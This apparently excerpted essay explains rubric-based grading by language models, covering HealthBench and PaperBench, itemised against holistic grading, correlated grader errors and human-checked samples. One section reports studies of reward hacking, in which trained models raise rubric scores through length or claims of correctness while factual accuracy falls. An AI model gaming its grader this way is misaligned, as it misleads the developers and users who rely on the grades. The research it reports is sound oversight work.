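Grading usually has no correct score to check against, so its closest human parallel is the job interview. In 1956 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted their later success poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and a simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old overall ratings had. Interviewers' intuitive ratings also became useful when given after the trait scores, and combining them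 with the average predicted performance best.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, a 2019 article by Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, adapts this into the *mediating assessments protocol* for company boards. The board chooses a handful of key aspects in advance, rates each using only the evidence about that aspect, and discusses the decision as a whole only after completing all the ratings. This limits the *halo effect*, in which a good impression of one aspect raises the scores for the others. The evidence for the protocol is much weaker than the evidence from interviews. A venture capital firm that adopted it thought it had made some better investments, but according to the article, measuring the effects will take years.

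Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because experienced people may notice how the aspects interact. Most rubrics for language models instead use a formula to set the final grade.

### How a model grades with a rubric

Experts write some rubrics, and language models write others, often from good sample answers. The grader, a language model, reads the task, the output and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met. It can receive all the criteria in one request or each in a separate request.

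In a common version of the formula, criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the output should do and negative for something it should avoid. The mark g_k is 1 if the criterion describes the output and 0 if it doesn't. The grade is

R = (sum of w_k × g_k over positive criteria + sum of |w_k| × (1 − g_k) over negative criteria) / sum of all |w_k|

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call and 3 for asking when the pain began, and has a weight of −2 for naming a definite diagnosis. A reply that advises the call, doesn't ask about the pain and avoids a diagnosis gets

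(5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7

With this combination rule, one wrong mark usually changes the grade only a little. But a reply that never mentions an emergency call can still score 0.5. Kahneman and colleagues suggest judging decisive aspects first instead of averaging them with the rest, and a rubric could do the same.

### Two large rubric tests

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, which took 41,180 judgments, or about 12 per summary.

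OpenAI also had physicians mark replies against 34 shared criteria, so that researchers can compare a model's marks with the physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments, with at least two for each combination of reply and criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The usual measure of agreement here is *macro F1*. For the mark "met", it counts how often grader and physician both chose it (TP), only the grader did (FP) and only the physician did (FN):

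F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The same formula gives a score for "not met", and macro F1 is the average of the two scores. The physicians marked "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always marked "met" would agree with them on 77% of marks, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 for a fresh sample. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for an open model, Gemma-4-31B, and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. So a model can agree with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. This is useful evidence, but the physicians often disagree, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard.

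Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out context or used ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better information in the test cases might therefore reduce disagreement, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

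*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used much longer rubrics to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. One of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. The team split every goal into smaller ones until an expert could check each in less than 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. A larger goal's score is a weighted average of the scores of the smaller goals it was split into.

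Software runs the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, so the grader can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. A model then marks the items. Its F1 was 0.83 on attempts at five papers that people had also graded, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Grading an attempt with the model cost about $66, whereas a human expert needed tens of hours. Starace and colleagues treated the human grades as the truth, so the 0.83 doesn't measure how often two experts would agree. They acknowledge that their grader is less accurate than an expert.

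They also tried a cheaper version that reads the code without running it. One model's scores on this version correlated only weakly with its scores on the full test (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so running the code evidently added a good deal of information.

### Itemised grades against overall grades

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether splitting a grade makes models agree more with human graders. In one task, experts and models judged how well an output followed a set of instructions, giving an overall grade from 1 to 5 and answering yes-or-no questions about each instruction. The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure agreement. It is 1 when two graders rank everything in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

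| What the model was asked for | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall grade | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Items, one request each | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Items, all in one request | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Each row compares the model with people who gave the same kind of grade. Splitting didn't help here, and it made the grading much worse when the model marked all the items together, because it then marked far too many of them "yes". This looks much like the interviewers' halo effect, and the remedy is also to judge each item separately. Results for school essays were mixed. Separate marks tended to help much more when the overall rubric was complicated than when it was simple.

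The experts' overall grades agreed only moderately (0.53) with the share of instructions they had marked as followed. That share weights every instruction equally, while a person may care much more about one than another. Even an AI that marked every item exactly as the experts did would not have reproduced their overall grades.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows that what the grader splits also matters. Suppose a reference answer gives six causes of a war and a student gives three of them. A grader that splits the student's answer into claims will find three correct claims and may give full marks, while a grader that splits the reference answer will look for six causes and find three missing.

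Zhang made incomplete answers by cutting complete ones in half, then had language models judge them. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them as incomplete when it split the answer, about 47% when it used an overall rubric that mentioned completeness, and 87% when it split the reference. For answers that repeated popular misconceptions, splitting the answer worked at least as well as the overall rubric. Testing with halved answers suits a grader that counts missing items. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, splitting the answer did better than the overall rubric.

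The ministry could use this approach to catch the four missing studies on school meals. Somebody could list the studies a good report should cite, and the grader could look for each one. But that only works if the person writing the list knows about the four missing studies.

A rubric can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a single score doesn't show the reasons behind it, whereas a list of marks shows a student or developer what to fix.

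### When a model trains on its rubric

Developers also use rubric grades as training rewards for tasks with no answer that a program can check, such as giving medical advice. Training then exploits the grader's mistakes, as it does with a learned step scorer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rubric grade as a sum:

grade = true quality + the grader's biases + random error

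A model can raise its grade by improving its work or by appealing to the grader's biases, for example by writing at length or declaring that its answer is correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when researchers regraded the answers and told the grader not to give credit for such declarations alone.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the grader from flaws in the rubric. They trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies marked the same answers against the same criteria.

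With the weak grader, training scores kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Of the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in the medical training and 65% later. With the stronger grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for things an answer only implied, or confused the general topic with the specific claim.

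The stronger grader could not correct for the rubric's flaws, however. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions, but when it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by about 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

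About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it could mislead. Training on such a rubric therefore rewards a model much more for adding content than for checking it. Mahmoud and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation. Their judges were also all language models, so people might not have preferred the original answers as strongly.

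Two remedies look promising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same criteria every time. Hiding 30–50% of the criteria worked best. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In their runs, this probability stopped rising at about the same point as the panel's scores, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

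### Graders that make the same mistakes

A developer who distrusts one grader may use three and take a vote, but the gain again depends on whether their errors are independent. If each grader is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they always err together. Voting on each move of the Towers of Hanoi worked because the small model's errors were mostly close to independent. Graders' errors seem to be much less independent.

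To measure this, Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Real models matched more often, especially if they shared a developer or a base design. More accurate models also matched more often. Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others, making any good model more likely to choose it.

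Goel and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for correct answers and the probability a model gives each option. A more capable grader makes fewer mistakes, but the model it grades is more likely to share those that remain, and the grader will mark those shared mistakes as correct.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this for rubric grading. They compared language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted mark and write no reasoning. The graders marked the same 5,003 items from seven sets of work that people had already graded. Because the two kinds of grader work so differently, one might expect them to make mistakes on different items.

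The language models mostly repeated the decision models' confident errors. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Sending the marks that a decision model was unsure about to a language model saved money, but even the best possible rule for choosing which marks to send raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader. More expensive language models made the same errors.

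"Wrong" here means different from the human mark, and on scales with several levels most of the graders were stricter than people. They may have shared a stricter standard for what deserves a 5 instead of a 4, rather than misunderstood the work in the same way. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern for research plans. Three models agreed with 89–98% of the experts' "not met" marks but only 22–49% of their "met" marks. A developer could correct for a constant difference in strictness, but the difference can vary with the type of criterion. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on one type of HealthBench criterion and stricter on another.

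Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that models grading student work tended to agree with one another more than human graders did. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the rubric clauses that a panel of model judges had disagreed on. The judges then agreed more often with one another but no more often with people.

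### What a human-checked sample can establish

Since nobody can check every mark, developers compare a sample of them with human marks. Suppose experts check 400 randomly chosen marks out of the 41,180 for Google's summaries and find 40 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of about

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) ≈ 0.03

The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%. The margin would be about the same if there were 41 million marks, because it depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of marks. So experts can estimate how often the grader is wrong even on marks they never looked at.

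The calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a grader that misunderstands one summary may get several of that summary's 12 marks wrong. The real margin is therefore wider, and it is better to sample marks from many summaries than many marks from a few.

An average can also hide errors on the most important items. Suppose 2% of the criteria concern emergencies. A sample of 400 would include only about eight of them, and a grader that was wrong on 30% of such items would still have a chance of about 6% of getting all eight right:

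0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06

Experts should therefore sample the critical criteria separately. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes a similar case for items on which human graders disagree. Such items made up more than a third of the total for every criterion in the study, and a single agreement score hid how differently model graders did on them.

The experts' marks need checking too. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians marked each item. They agreed on 75.6% of the items that were worded identically for both. Two people guessing, but giving each mark as often as the physicians did, would have agreed on about half. Further reviewers settled the disagreements, and the researchers tested candidate graders against the final marks. If they had used only one physician's marks, they might have counted some of a grader's correct judgments as errors.

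Researchers also have to decide how much agreement is enough. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians marked answers to 159 questions, three for each of 53 conditions. They had not helped write the rubrics, and they did not see one another's marks or the model grader's. The model grader passed if its agreement score was at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its margin of error included their average. The second option is odd because a smaller sample widens the margin and so makes the test easier to pass. All the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the grader might do worse on answers in another model's style.

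A sample drawn before training is even weaker evidence of the grader's accuracy afterwards. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the model learned to produce the kinds of answer that the weak grader misjudged. Developers would have to keep drawing new samples as the model changes.

A sample of marks can't reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks. To find a missing criterion, people have to judge some of the work as a whole, without the rubric, and compare their verdicts with the rubric's grades. The ministry's statistician could do this for 30 reports. If a report scored 95% on the rubric but the statistician thought it was worthless, the statistician and the official could work out why and add a question about missing studies.
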